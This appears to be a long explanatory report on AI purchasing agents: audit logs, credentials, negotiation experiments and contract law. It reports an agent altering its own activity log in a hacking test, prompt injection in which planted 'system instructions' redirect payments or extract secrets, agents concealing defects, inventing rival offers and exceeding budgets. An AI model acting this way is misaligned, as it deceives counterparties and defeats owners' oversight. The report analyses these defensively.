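| Tool calls | Each search, page visit and form, with the result |
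| Messages | The full text in both directions |
| Offer | The supplier's terms as the agent received them, including the 36-month clause |
| Acceptance | The exact text or click, with the credential used |
| Approvals | What the owner saw, what she answered and who she was logged in as |
| Time | The date and time of every entry, from a reliable clock |

The record needs a copy of the supplier's terms, not just a link, because the supplier may change the page. It also needs the model version, because providers update their models and an investigator who repeats the task next year may get different behaviour. Any reasoning the model writes down is worth saving too. Qwen's log, for example, included doubts about sending unsolicited invoices. But a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its choice, so they are weaker evidence than the log of its actions.

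Logs can be complete but not linked to one another. Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are correct, but nothing connects the charge to that instruction.

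Luitel suggests giving each task a random reference number that every company stores with its own records. The provider would sign a record linking that number to the user, the agent and the limits, and the retailer would check it before selling. In the shirt case, the retailer would see "no purchase" and stop the sale. The design is sensible, but it requires three companies to cooperate and the retailer to give up a sale.

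### Storing the log

Whoever keeps a log may later want to change it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 20, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 21. They could hide this by recomputing every later hash, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service. The hashes in a rewritten log won't match the outsider's copy. The method exposes later changes, but it can't correct an entry that was false from the start or restore a deleted log.

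The agent must not be able to edit the log. In the AISI hacking test, the agent running on Mythos 5 changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The ordinary software around the model should therefore write the log entries and store them where the agent cannot access them.

It is easiest to let the provider keep the record, because its systems already handle the messages and tool calls. But the owner may blame the provider if something goes wrong, so she should keep her own copy. The supplier should keep the credential, the offer and the acceptance. Merchants may need further evidence when a customer disputes an agent's purchase, and Pinsent Masons advise retailers to ask their payment companies now what to retain. AP2's specification lists who may be able to supply each mandate and receipt but sets no retention period.

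How long to keep the log depends on the deal. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, though an ordinary purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk. Six months would be far too short for the packaging contract, with 30 payments and $27,000 still to come. In most US states, a buyer or seller of goods has four years to sue after a breach, so the main records could matter for about seven years. The owner can delete records of unsuccessful searches much sooner.

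She should be able to read everything. A supplier needs only its own correspondence and the credential, and shouldn't see the highest price she was willing to pay. The provider's staff should have access only to investigate a fault or a dispute. The log shouldn't contain passwords or private keys. Personal details can be kept in a separate file, with only their hash in the main log, so that she can delete a customer's address without breaking the chain.

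### Stolen keys

A thief with the agent's private key can make signatures indistinguishable from the agent's. Many agents have even less protection, because they use keys or tokens that work for anyone who presents them. NIST warns that people often leave these unprotected in settings files and logs, and that their loss has caused many serious security incidents.

One defence is to require proof of a private key along with the token, as in the five steps above, and to store that key in hardware from which software can't copy it. Another is to make credentials expire quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity, tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model, with a fresh check before every critical operation. If a credential lasts ten minutes, an agent can keep renewing it all day,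 but a thief who steals a copy can use it for ten minutes at most. A thief who controls the computer running the agent can renew the credential too. In that case, the owner's spending limits cap her loss, provided that somebody outside that computer enforces them.

### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

An attacker may not need a signing key to cause an unwanted purchase. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. Misleading product information or messages from another agent can influence the shopping agent before the signing stage, leading it to sign a purchase the user did not want, with every signature valid. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier version of AP2, arguing that signed mandates protect the transaction but not the reasoning that produced it.

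Even without an attack, an agent can agree to a deal its owner didn't foresee. If she signs "reduce packaging costs" with no limit on contract length, a cheap 36-month contract satisfies her mandate. The records will show that she granted the authority and that the agent stayed within it, but they can't show that she foresaw a three-year deal or read the screen before pressing "approve". Approval fatigue further weakens the record as evidence of what she decided.

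A payment record also leaves out promises that involve no payment. If the agent emails a supplier to say that the shop will buy from nobody else next year, that promise will be recorded only in the message log, not in any mandate or receipt.

Signed records are still well worth having, because they can settle whether the owner set a $10,000 limit, whether the supplier received it and whether anyone changed the terms afterwards. Without them, the two sides would have to argue over those facts before reaching the harder question of what the owner meant.

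### Privacy

Checking every agent could create a detailed record of what people buy. South and colleagues acknowledge that a login provider involved in each check could track a user's agents across services. A supplier may also ask for more than it needs, such as the owner's home address for an order of boxes.

Giving each supplier a different identifier for the same customer makes it harder for suppliers to combine their records, but the login provider can still see all the identifiers. Credentials that the supplier can check without contacting the login provider do more to prevent tracking, although the supplier still needs a way to find out when a credential has been revoked.

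Selective disclosure lets an agent withhold credential items that a supplier requests but doesn't need. The owner's software replaces each item in the credential with a hash of the item combined with a random number, and she signs the list of hashes. Her agent gives the supplier only the items it needs, with their random numbers. The supplier recomputes those hashes and checks that they are in the signed list, but learns nothing useful from the other hashes. AP2 uses this method and requires agents to reveal only the items needed for the check.

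It works less well for spending limits. If the supplier sees that the agent may commit $10,000, it knows how much it can ask for, but if the agent hides the figure, the supplier can't check the offer against it. Mathematical methods can prove that a hidden number is large enough without revealing it, but they add complexity. A simpler solution is for the owner's bank to approve or reject each proposed deal. The bank already sees her payments, so she gives up little extra privacy. But it would also have to learn the length of each contract, or it would approve the packaging deal as a $900 purchase.

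## Letting the agent negotiate: what experiments show about the deals it makes

A credential with the right limits would have stopped the packaging contract, but it doesn't ensure that the shop owner gets a good price. If she authorises up to $500 for a batch of boxes, an agent that pays $499 passes every check, even if the supplier would have taken $400. Since 2025, researchers have run more than 200,000 negotiations between AI agents, nearly all simulated, to study the deals the agents make.

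### How two agents reach a price

Suppose the owner's agent wants to buy 1,000 boxes. Another supplier has offered them for $500, so that is the most she would sensibly pay. This is her reservation price, the worst price at which she would still rather have the deal than not. The seller's reservation price is $400, because another shop would pay that much. The negotiation might go like this:

1. Each side gives its agent a private limit, $500 for the buyer and $400 for the seller. Neither agent knows the other's limit.
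2. The buyer's agent opens with an offer of $380.
3. The seller's agent replies with $480.
4. They make counter-offers of $410 and $450. After each one, the agent receiving it can accept, make another offer or walk away.
5. The buyer's agent offers $430, and the seller's agent accepts.

Surplus is what each side gains compared with having no deal. The buyer's surplus is $500 − $430 = $70, and the seller's is $430 − $400 = $30. The two add up to $100 at any price, so haggling only divides that sum. At $520 the buyer's surplus would be −$20, and she would be better off with no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, scores buyers with the same formula, counts no deal as zero, and tells the agent never to accept a price above its limit.

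Other terms can increase the total. If a single large delivery saves the supplier $40 and the owner has room for the boxes, agreeing to it gives them $140 to divide.

The owner has $10,000 to spend, but 1,000 boxes may be worth less than that to her. An agent that knows her budget but not her reservation price, the most she would pay for the boxes, may bargain as though she were willing to spend the full $10,000.

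### Buyers that broke their budgets

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which, 10 percent of the time, agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum. With a mid-range budget, the rate rose towards 20 percent. The study appears to be *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covered electronics, vehicles and property.

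In one experiment, nine models bargained with one another and with themselves, each as both buyer and seller. Every pairing negotiated over 50 real products at five budget levels, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Buyers had instructions to reject any deal over budget and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

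| Model | Buyer went over budget (%) | Seller sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

Only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded 10 percent, and the nine models averaged 3.7 percent. No buyer went over budget at the two most generous budget levels, so if the overall rates weight all five levels equally, Qwen2.5-7B must have averaged nearly 20 percent at the other three. The law firm's figures therefore fit the weakest agent in the study but greatly overstate the problem for the rest.

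Individual failures could still be expensive. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer with $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it.

Some buyers also paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had generous budgets. In samples of these conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it, and the seller then set its price near that figure. Even when they didn't pay above retail, agents with more money bargained less. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom.

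The owner can prevent much of this by giving the negotiating agent a maximum price for each item and keeping her total budget in separate software. The finding is also another reason to hide her spending limit from suppliers.

All nine models are now old, so their overspending rates are best treated as historical. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that more capable models captured more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off. Overspending is also the easiest of these failures to prevent, because software can check a price against a limit whichever model negotiates, but getting a good price within the limit is harder.

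### What a stronger model gains

Newer models do bargain, though not equally well. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and measured how much of each bargaining range they kept. A model that accepted the supplier's opening quote would score 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 worst with 0.596, and no model got prices down to the supplier's cost. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

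*PieArena* (2026) concluded that frontier agents had reached the level of MBA students in negotiation. It drew on more than 25,000 negotiations by agents and 167 human sessions at an elite business school.

The best evidence on agents trading real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a Slack marketplace, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods in person, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

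Anthropic ran the market four times, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, without knowing it. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

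The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. This was a small group of colleagues trading cheap goods, and they may not have cared much about a few dollars. But a business owner would also have trouble noticing that her agent was weak, because she can't see the price a better agent would have got. A second quote would give her a price to compare.

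In the older simulations, having a weaker agent hurt sellers more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 1 to 2 percent more against a strong seller than buyers with strong agents did. Sellers with weaker agents earned 7 to 14 percent less against a strong buyer. These figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. If the pattern holds, a small supplier has more reason than the shop owner to worry about using a weaker model.

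In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good, but concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. The shop owner may therefore gain more from spending an extra ten minutes explaining what she needs than from giving advice on how to haggle.

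### Whether telling an agent to be tough helps

Some participants in Anthropic's first market told their agents to negotiate hard, but they did not sell significantly more items, get significantly better prices or pay less for what they bought. Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference came from their higher asking prices. When Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

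*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found that manner does matter. In it, 278 people wrote the instructions for 451 agents, which met in 180,098 negotiations over a tenancy, a job contract and the price of furniture. According to MIT Sloan, the study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

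Agents instructed to be warm, meaning friendly and attentive to the other side's needs, earned more overall because they reached agreement more often, although they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but more of their negotiations failed. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. If toughness raises the gain from each deal but lowers the number of deals, its overall effect may be small, and 69 people trading household goods would be too few to detect it. A tougher agent suits an owner with several possible suppliers, since she can lose one deal and try another supplier. If only one supplier makes the boxes she needs, a warm agent is safer.

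Preparation may help more than either. An earlier version of the paper, covering about 120,000 negotiations, describes the prompt that did best across the paper's main measures. It told the agent to work out its priorities, acceptable price range, walk-away point and strategy before starting, to consider what the other side might want, and to keep these notes private. The agent reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed for itself. The owner could easily give an agent the same instructions.

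### A contract between two companies' agents

In 2026, two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that a pair of AI agents had agreed a price, signed a contract and carried it out. ClawBank sets up legal entities, bank accounts and digital wallets for agents. Shodai makes software that tracks agreements. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, told Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, that he had given the agents a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy something from it or sell it something.

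The agents chose to trade a logo. By the companies' account, they negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and conditions for accepting the work, and settled on a single milestone. They signed through an ordinary e-signature service, then linked the signed document to a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed steps automatically. This created a Ricardian contract, an idea from 1996 for a single agreement that works as both legal prose and computer code.

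Each agent acted through a legal entity, but Conder set the goal, ClawBank supplied the agents, and Shodai, which Bryan Peters co-founded, supplied the agreement software. Conder said it "was not a scripted demo". Still, he seems to have given both agents the same goal, so the people behind the buyer and the seller both wanted a deal, which makes it a poor test of bargaining. The account also comes from the two firms selling the technology, and Unchained doesn't give the price or the entities' names.

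The deal suggests that an agent can get from a very vague goal to a signed document using mostly ordinary tools, whatever the document's legal force.

### Four failures to look for before signing

An owner reviewing a proposed deal needs to see the final terms and how the agent arrived at them. The experiments point to four failures that she or her software can look for in the log.

| Failure | Sign in the record | Check before signing |
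|---|---|---|
| Taking the first offer | Only one proposal, or an acceptance soon after the first arrived | Require three quotes or a fixed waiting period, then have software rank them by total cost |
| Giving way under pressure | Several concessions in a row with nothing in return, or a mention of the budget | Compare the terms with the best other quote, and list what each concession gained |
| False statements | A claim about a rival offer, deadline or product that matches no saved document | Ask for the source of each claim, and put the seller's important claims into the contract |
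| Obeying planted text | Instructions to software in a supplier's page or message, then a sudden change of plan | Give a fresh model only the mandate and the bare terms, and ask whether they match |

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if the order included everything requested, and the gain was larger when the price was lower.

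When the search returned the three best matches, some agents came close to the best possible result. But they tended to buy from whichever business sent a proposal first. First proposals won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and in most cases third proposals almost never won. Being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

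Taking the first offer did no harm if the competing offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a companion test of search rankings. But other results suggest that it can leave customers worse off. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to talk to unsuitable businesses and accept their early proposals.

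Those models are more than a year old, but the problem persists. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that frontier models selling to several possible buyers focused on the bids they already had instead of looking for other buyers. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing message, found such a strong preference for the first option that the paper warns other researchers to control for this bias.

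Requiring three quotes is an easy remedy, but the agent may not seriously consider two of them, so software, not the agent, should rank them. For an urgent order, the owner might accept one quote and pay a little more.

### Giving way under pressure

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents facing difficult counterparties. It measured "faithful success", roughly a good result achieved without betraying the user. Faithful success fell by 7 percentage points when counterparties made very low offers and by 9 when they refused to move. False urgency and claims of authority had almost no effect on how often agents broke their users' rules. These results are reassuring about the crudest sales tricks, but they suggest that a supplier can do well simply by being stubborn. When the other side refused to move, agents could always escalate, but they did so in only 56 percent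 of cases.

Knowing more about the other side does not reliably make an agent bargain harder. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents that knew the other side's reservation price made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they got no better price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that in deals with several terms, agents worked out what the other side valued, then often gave it away without getting much they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the result.

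The researchers also had agents state what they wanted in return before each concession. Individual messages looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The owner should therefore judge a concession by the contract, not the agent's explanation. For example, if the agent accepted a longer term in return for a discount, the discount should appear in the price.

Agents also agree to deals very readily. In *E-Commerce Bench*, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. That may have been right in a simulation that offered many worthwhile deals, but an owner should be suspicious of a purchasing agent that never walks away from a deal.

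### False statements by either side

An agent can lie for its owner or believe the other side's lies. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a seller's agent knew a car had a serious transmission fault and had instructions to get the highest price regardless of fairness. All the seller models withheld the fault when revealing it threatened the sale. A second model monitoring for deception flagged 83 to 179 events per 100 negotiations. Sellers got higher prices when nobody monitored them. Larger models were not consistently more or less deceptive than smaller ones.

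The instruction practically invited concealment, so these rates are weak evidence of how an agent with a more decent mandate would behave. But agents also mislead in milder conditions. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a reservation price of $1.29 called $1.95, 51 percent more, a "fair price". Human sellers often make such claims, and careful buyers ignore them.

An invented rival offer is worse, because the buyer may act on it. A BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is a negotiator's best option if talks fail. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most often o4-mini, made one up to gain leverage. In the boxes example, the owner's agent might claim to have a quote for $410 when her only other quote is $500. The claim could save her money, but it would leave a written lie in her name.

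Agents sometimes make up facts for no obvious purpose. One agent in Anthropic's market, while arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. A ban on lying for profit wouldn't cover this, so the shop owner's mandate forbids the agent from stating any fact about her that she hasn't supplied.

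A model that reads only the conversation cannot easily catch such claims. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), an agent chose between two bidders using only a transcript, and one of its criteria was whether a bidder sounded professional and reliable, which a fluent liar can do. Checking a claim against a document, or asking the supplier to guarantee it in the contract, gives the owner more protection.

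Developers still have to decide how hard an honest agent should bargain. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Obeying text planted by the other side

Prompt injection means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. In Bansal and colleagues' market, one fake restaurant description included a false ending, followed by a "system instruction" that customers' agents must always choose that restaurant. A stronger version used a made-up emergency and a false report that health inspectors had closed a competitor. Other descriptions used ordinary sales tricks, such as false awards and made-up reviews.

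Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models did badly, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the sales tricks but was sometimes misled by the invented emergency.

Planted text can extract secrets as well as money. In the earlier version of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues describe how the agent that claimed the most value used an injected command to make opponents reveal their positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent. A supplier that used this method might win a good contract but lose the customer's future business.

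Newer tests show that the weakness persists, at least in some models. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, planted text raised the breach rate by 16 percentage points, more than any other change in the counterparty's language. It also reduced faithful success in all 17 models. Several of the models were small, including one with fewer than a billion parameters, so the average probably overstates the risk with a frontier model.

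Sellers' agents are vulnerable too. Gilbert + Tobin recounts that an American car dealer's chatbot accepted a customer's offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called it "a legally binding offer". The customer could type his instructions straight into the chat, so he didn't need hidden text. A rule in the dealer's software that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the chatbot from accepting the offer.

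## Whether the deal binds, and whom

Software can't make an offer binding by calling it "a legally binding offer", as the car dealer's chatbot did with its $1 price. Courts apply contract and agency law, most of which is older than computers, and a few statutes on automated deals. If the shop owner lives in an American state, those statutes make it hard for her to escape the packaging contract merely because no human on her side read it. Whether she owes the $32,400 depends more on what the supplier knew and on what she did when the first boxes arrived.

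### Why not reading a contract is a weak defence

Contract law mostly ignores the parties' private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct gave the buyer good reason to think he was serious. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, uses the case to show that courts judge one side's intent by what its behaviour reasonably conveys to the other. For the same reason, people who sign a contract without reading it are usually still bound by it.

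There are exceptions. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026), a note by a British law firm, explains that an online seller's terms bind a buyer only if the seller does enough to bring them to the buyer's attention before the contract is formed. English courts also expect more prominent notice of unusually harsh terms. If only software saw the page, a buyer could argue that nobody had drawn her attention to a 36-month clause in the small print, but the seller would answer that she had chosen to have software read the terms for her.

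Zehmer signed something himself, whereas the shop owner only gave an agent a goal. Gervais and Nay argue that she still supplies the intent the law requires by deciding to use the system for transactions.

### The statutes on automated contracts

| Law | Where it applies | Effect on a deal no human reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), section 14 | Every US state except New York, and the District of Columbia, when the parties have agreed to deal electronically | Two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the terms |
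| Federal E-SIGN Act | Interstate and foreign commerce, including New York's. A state that adopts UETA can replace E-SIGN's general rules with it | A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because software helped form it, if the software's act is attributable to the person it would bind |
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting | Only where a country enacts it | The lack of human review isn't a sufficient reason to deny the contract effect |

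Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* gives the adoption figures for UETA, a model text that each state passes for itself. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats the Act's rule on programs word for word.

Both American statutes call such software an "electronic agent". E-SIGN's definition, reproduced by OpenJurist, covers any program that starts an action or responds to a record without a person reviewing it at the time, which includes today's AI agents. But UETA's drafters, writing in 1999, mostly had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts under preset conditions. In their official comments, they describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for what it does. They also foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

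These statutes remove only one objection to the contract. Under section 14 of UETA, ordinary contract law still determines the terms. E-SIGN protects an automated contract only when the software's act is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as printed in GovInfo's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, but that provision doesn't define when an act is attributable. UETA is slightly more specific, since its section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own.

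This reasoning is somewhat harder to apply to an open-ended goal. Gilbert + Tobin quote the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Unlike the carmaker, which had decided what to order and when, the shop owner had decided only that she wanted lower costs. Scholz's objection would be strong if the agent had taken out a loan. It is weaker for packaging, because she gave the agent a budget and let it deal with suppliers, so she evidently meant it to buy something.

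UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the mistake's effect if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. This rule might protect a customer who accidentally orders 100 candles from an AI-run shop, but it doesn't protect the shop owner, because her own agent made the error.

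### The UN model law and unexpected acts

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law for automation in international contracts (UN Information Service, 2024). That December the UN General Assembly recommended that countries consider it, but the recommendation doesn't make it law anywhere.

Article 7 lets the parties agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's acts. If they haven't, it attributes an act to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists facts that can help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to the shop owner, though her provider controls some of the settings. Attributing an act to someone doesn't by itself make that person liable.

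Under Article 8, the other side can't rely on an automated act if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that this person didn't expect it. Countries can leave this article out.

The packaging contract might not meet the first condition. Long contracts are a common way to get a lower price, so an owner who asks for lower costs and sets no limit on length could reasonably expect one. Her better argument is that the total is more than three times her budget. To meet the second condition, she would need to show that the supplier had reason to know this. A signed credential with a $10,000 limit would be enough, but a supplier that received only an email saying "we accept" would probably be entitled to rely on it.

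Businesses that deal with each other regularly can avoid much of this by agreeing their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for such agreements, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. A small shop whose agent has just found a supplier will have no such agreement with it.

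### A tool or an agent

Lawyers disagree about whether to treat an AI agent as a tool or to apply the rules for human agents. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, takes the first view in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes loyalty and can be liable for losses, so it needs assets of its own. Software meets none of these requirements. DeMott therefore considers it an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, however independently it operates.

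A recent appeal gives this view some support. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's shopping assistant, Comet. The court had paused the injunction in March. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* reports that Judge Milan Smith compared Comet to an ordinary browser, since Apple doesn't visit Amazon when someone opens the site in Safari. It quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

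The ruling concerned laws against unauthorised computer access, not contracts. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that the ruling depended on how Comet works and does not rule out claims in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs). A website whose terms forbid agents may therefore have a contract claim against a user who sends one. No published ruling seems to have decided whether a purchase by an agent built on a language model binds its user.

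In most disputes, the same person is bound under both views. The views differ when the agent had no permission and the owner never dealt with the supplier. Suppose the shop's agent finds a supplier by itself, writes from an address belonging to the agent service, and claims to have the owner's full authority. Under agency law, an agent can't create authority by claiming to have it, so the owner might owe nothing. A human agent who did this would normally have to compensate the supplier, because people who deal on another's behalf implicitly guarantee that they have permission, but software can't pay compensation. *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026) describes the same problem with agents that have wallets, because these agents can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do.

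On the tool view, the contract binds the owner because she set the software to work. That seems the better answer here, since she could have limited the agent or required approval before it signed, while the supplier couldn't see her instructions.

But the tool view is harder to apply when the supplier knew about a limit. Under agency law, a supplier that has read a $10,000 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $32,400, so apparent authority wouldn't bind the buyer. A tool has no authority to exceed, so a court would have to reach the same result through the law of mistake. DeMott accepts that the rules on apparent authority could still help to decide who is liable. Mik doubts that courts need them if the software is a tool. She adds that they require the third party to see two separate entities, and she wouldn't distinguish Amazon from a bot on its website. Her objection is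 persuasive for a shop's own chatbot, but less so for a message signed "AI purchasing agent for Ana Ruiz", which names two parties.

Agency law could also hurt the owner, because it often treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows. Her agent read the 36-month clause, so a court might treat her as having read it. Mik urges caution because it is difficult to extract "knowledge" from a neural network. That difficulty applies to what a model learned in training, but the agent's log would show whether it had opened the supplier's terms.

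### What the other accounts add

*Agents Aren't Agents* focuses more on the user than the supplier. It warns that the word "agent" may lead people to assume that the software owes them loyalty, although its developer and the company hosting it also steer it and can override the user's instructions. In the paper's example of an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers, the author's legal agent is the company, not the software. Similarly, if a service undertakes to find suppliers for the shop owner, the provider may owe her an agent's duties, though its terms of service will probably try to reduce them. This warning is useful, but it doesn't settle who has to pay the packaging supplier.

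Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify problems for engineers to prevent, including unclear authority, rogue acts and third parties who don't know what an agent may do. Part of their solution uses APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, because an order system can refuse a request outside set limits. They would also train models to respect duties of loyalty, which they find missing from computer science's account of agents. These measures would prevent some disputes, but courts still need a rule for disputed deals that the measures fail to prevent.

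Gervais and Nay keep more of the language of agency. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to human principals through existing rules, such as those on electronic agents and employers' liability. Their approach would attribute the packaging contract to the same owner as DeMott's. The difference may matter more if the agent lies. To prove fraud, a supplier usually has to show an intention to deceive, and an owner who didn't know of the lie had none. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, which could fill that gap. Filling it this way would also expose an owner to a fraud claim over a lie she had never seen, so courts would have to apply the factors carefully.

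### Making the software a legal person

Another proposal is to let the agent be a party to the contract. Companies can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and a legislature could in principle give software the same status. An agent with its own money could pay for its mistakes, and courts wouldn't need to find a human intention behind a deal that no human foresaw. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

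The main objection to making agents legal persons is that it could protect the people behind the software from liability. Suppose the owner's agent were a legal person with $2,000 in its account when it signed the packaging contract. The supplier could collect at most $2,000 of the $32,400. The owner would keep the savings if the boxes were a bargain, but could abandon the agent and start another if they weren't.

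Limited companies raise the same problem, but lawmakers allow them because a cautious supplier can check a company's accounts or ask its owner for a guarantee. Personhood for software might be tolerable with similar protections, such as a minimum capital requirement. But a guarantee makes the owner liable again, so the supplier gains nothing from the agent's separate status. Gervais and Nay note that several American states already let an AI system run a limited liability company. This weakens the case for creating a new kind of legal person. They conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to humans achieves the practical aims of personhood.

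### Moffatt and the Hangzhou chatbot

Air Canada tried an argument close to the personhood argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

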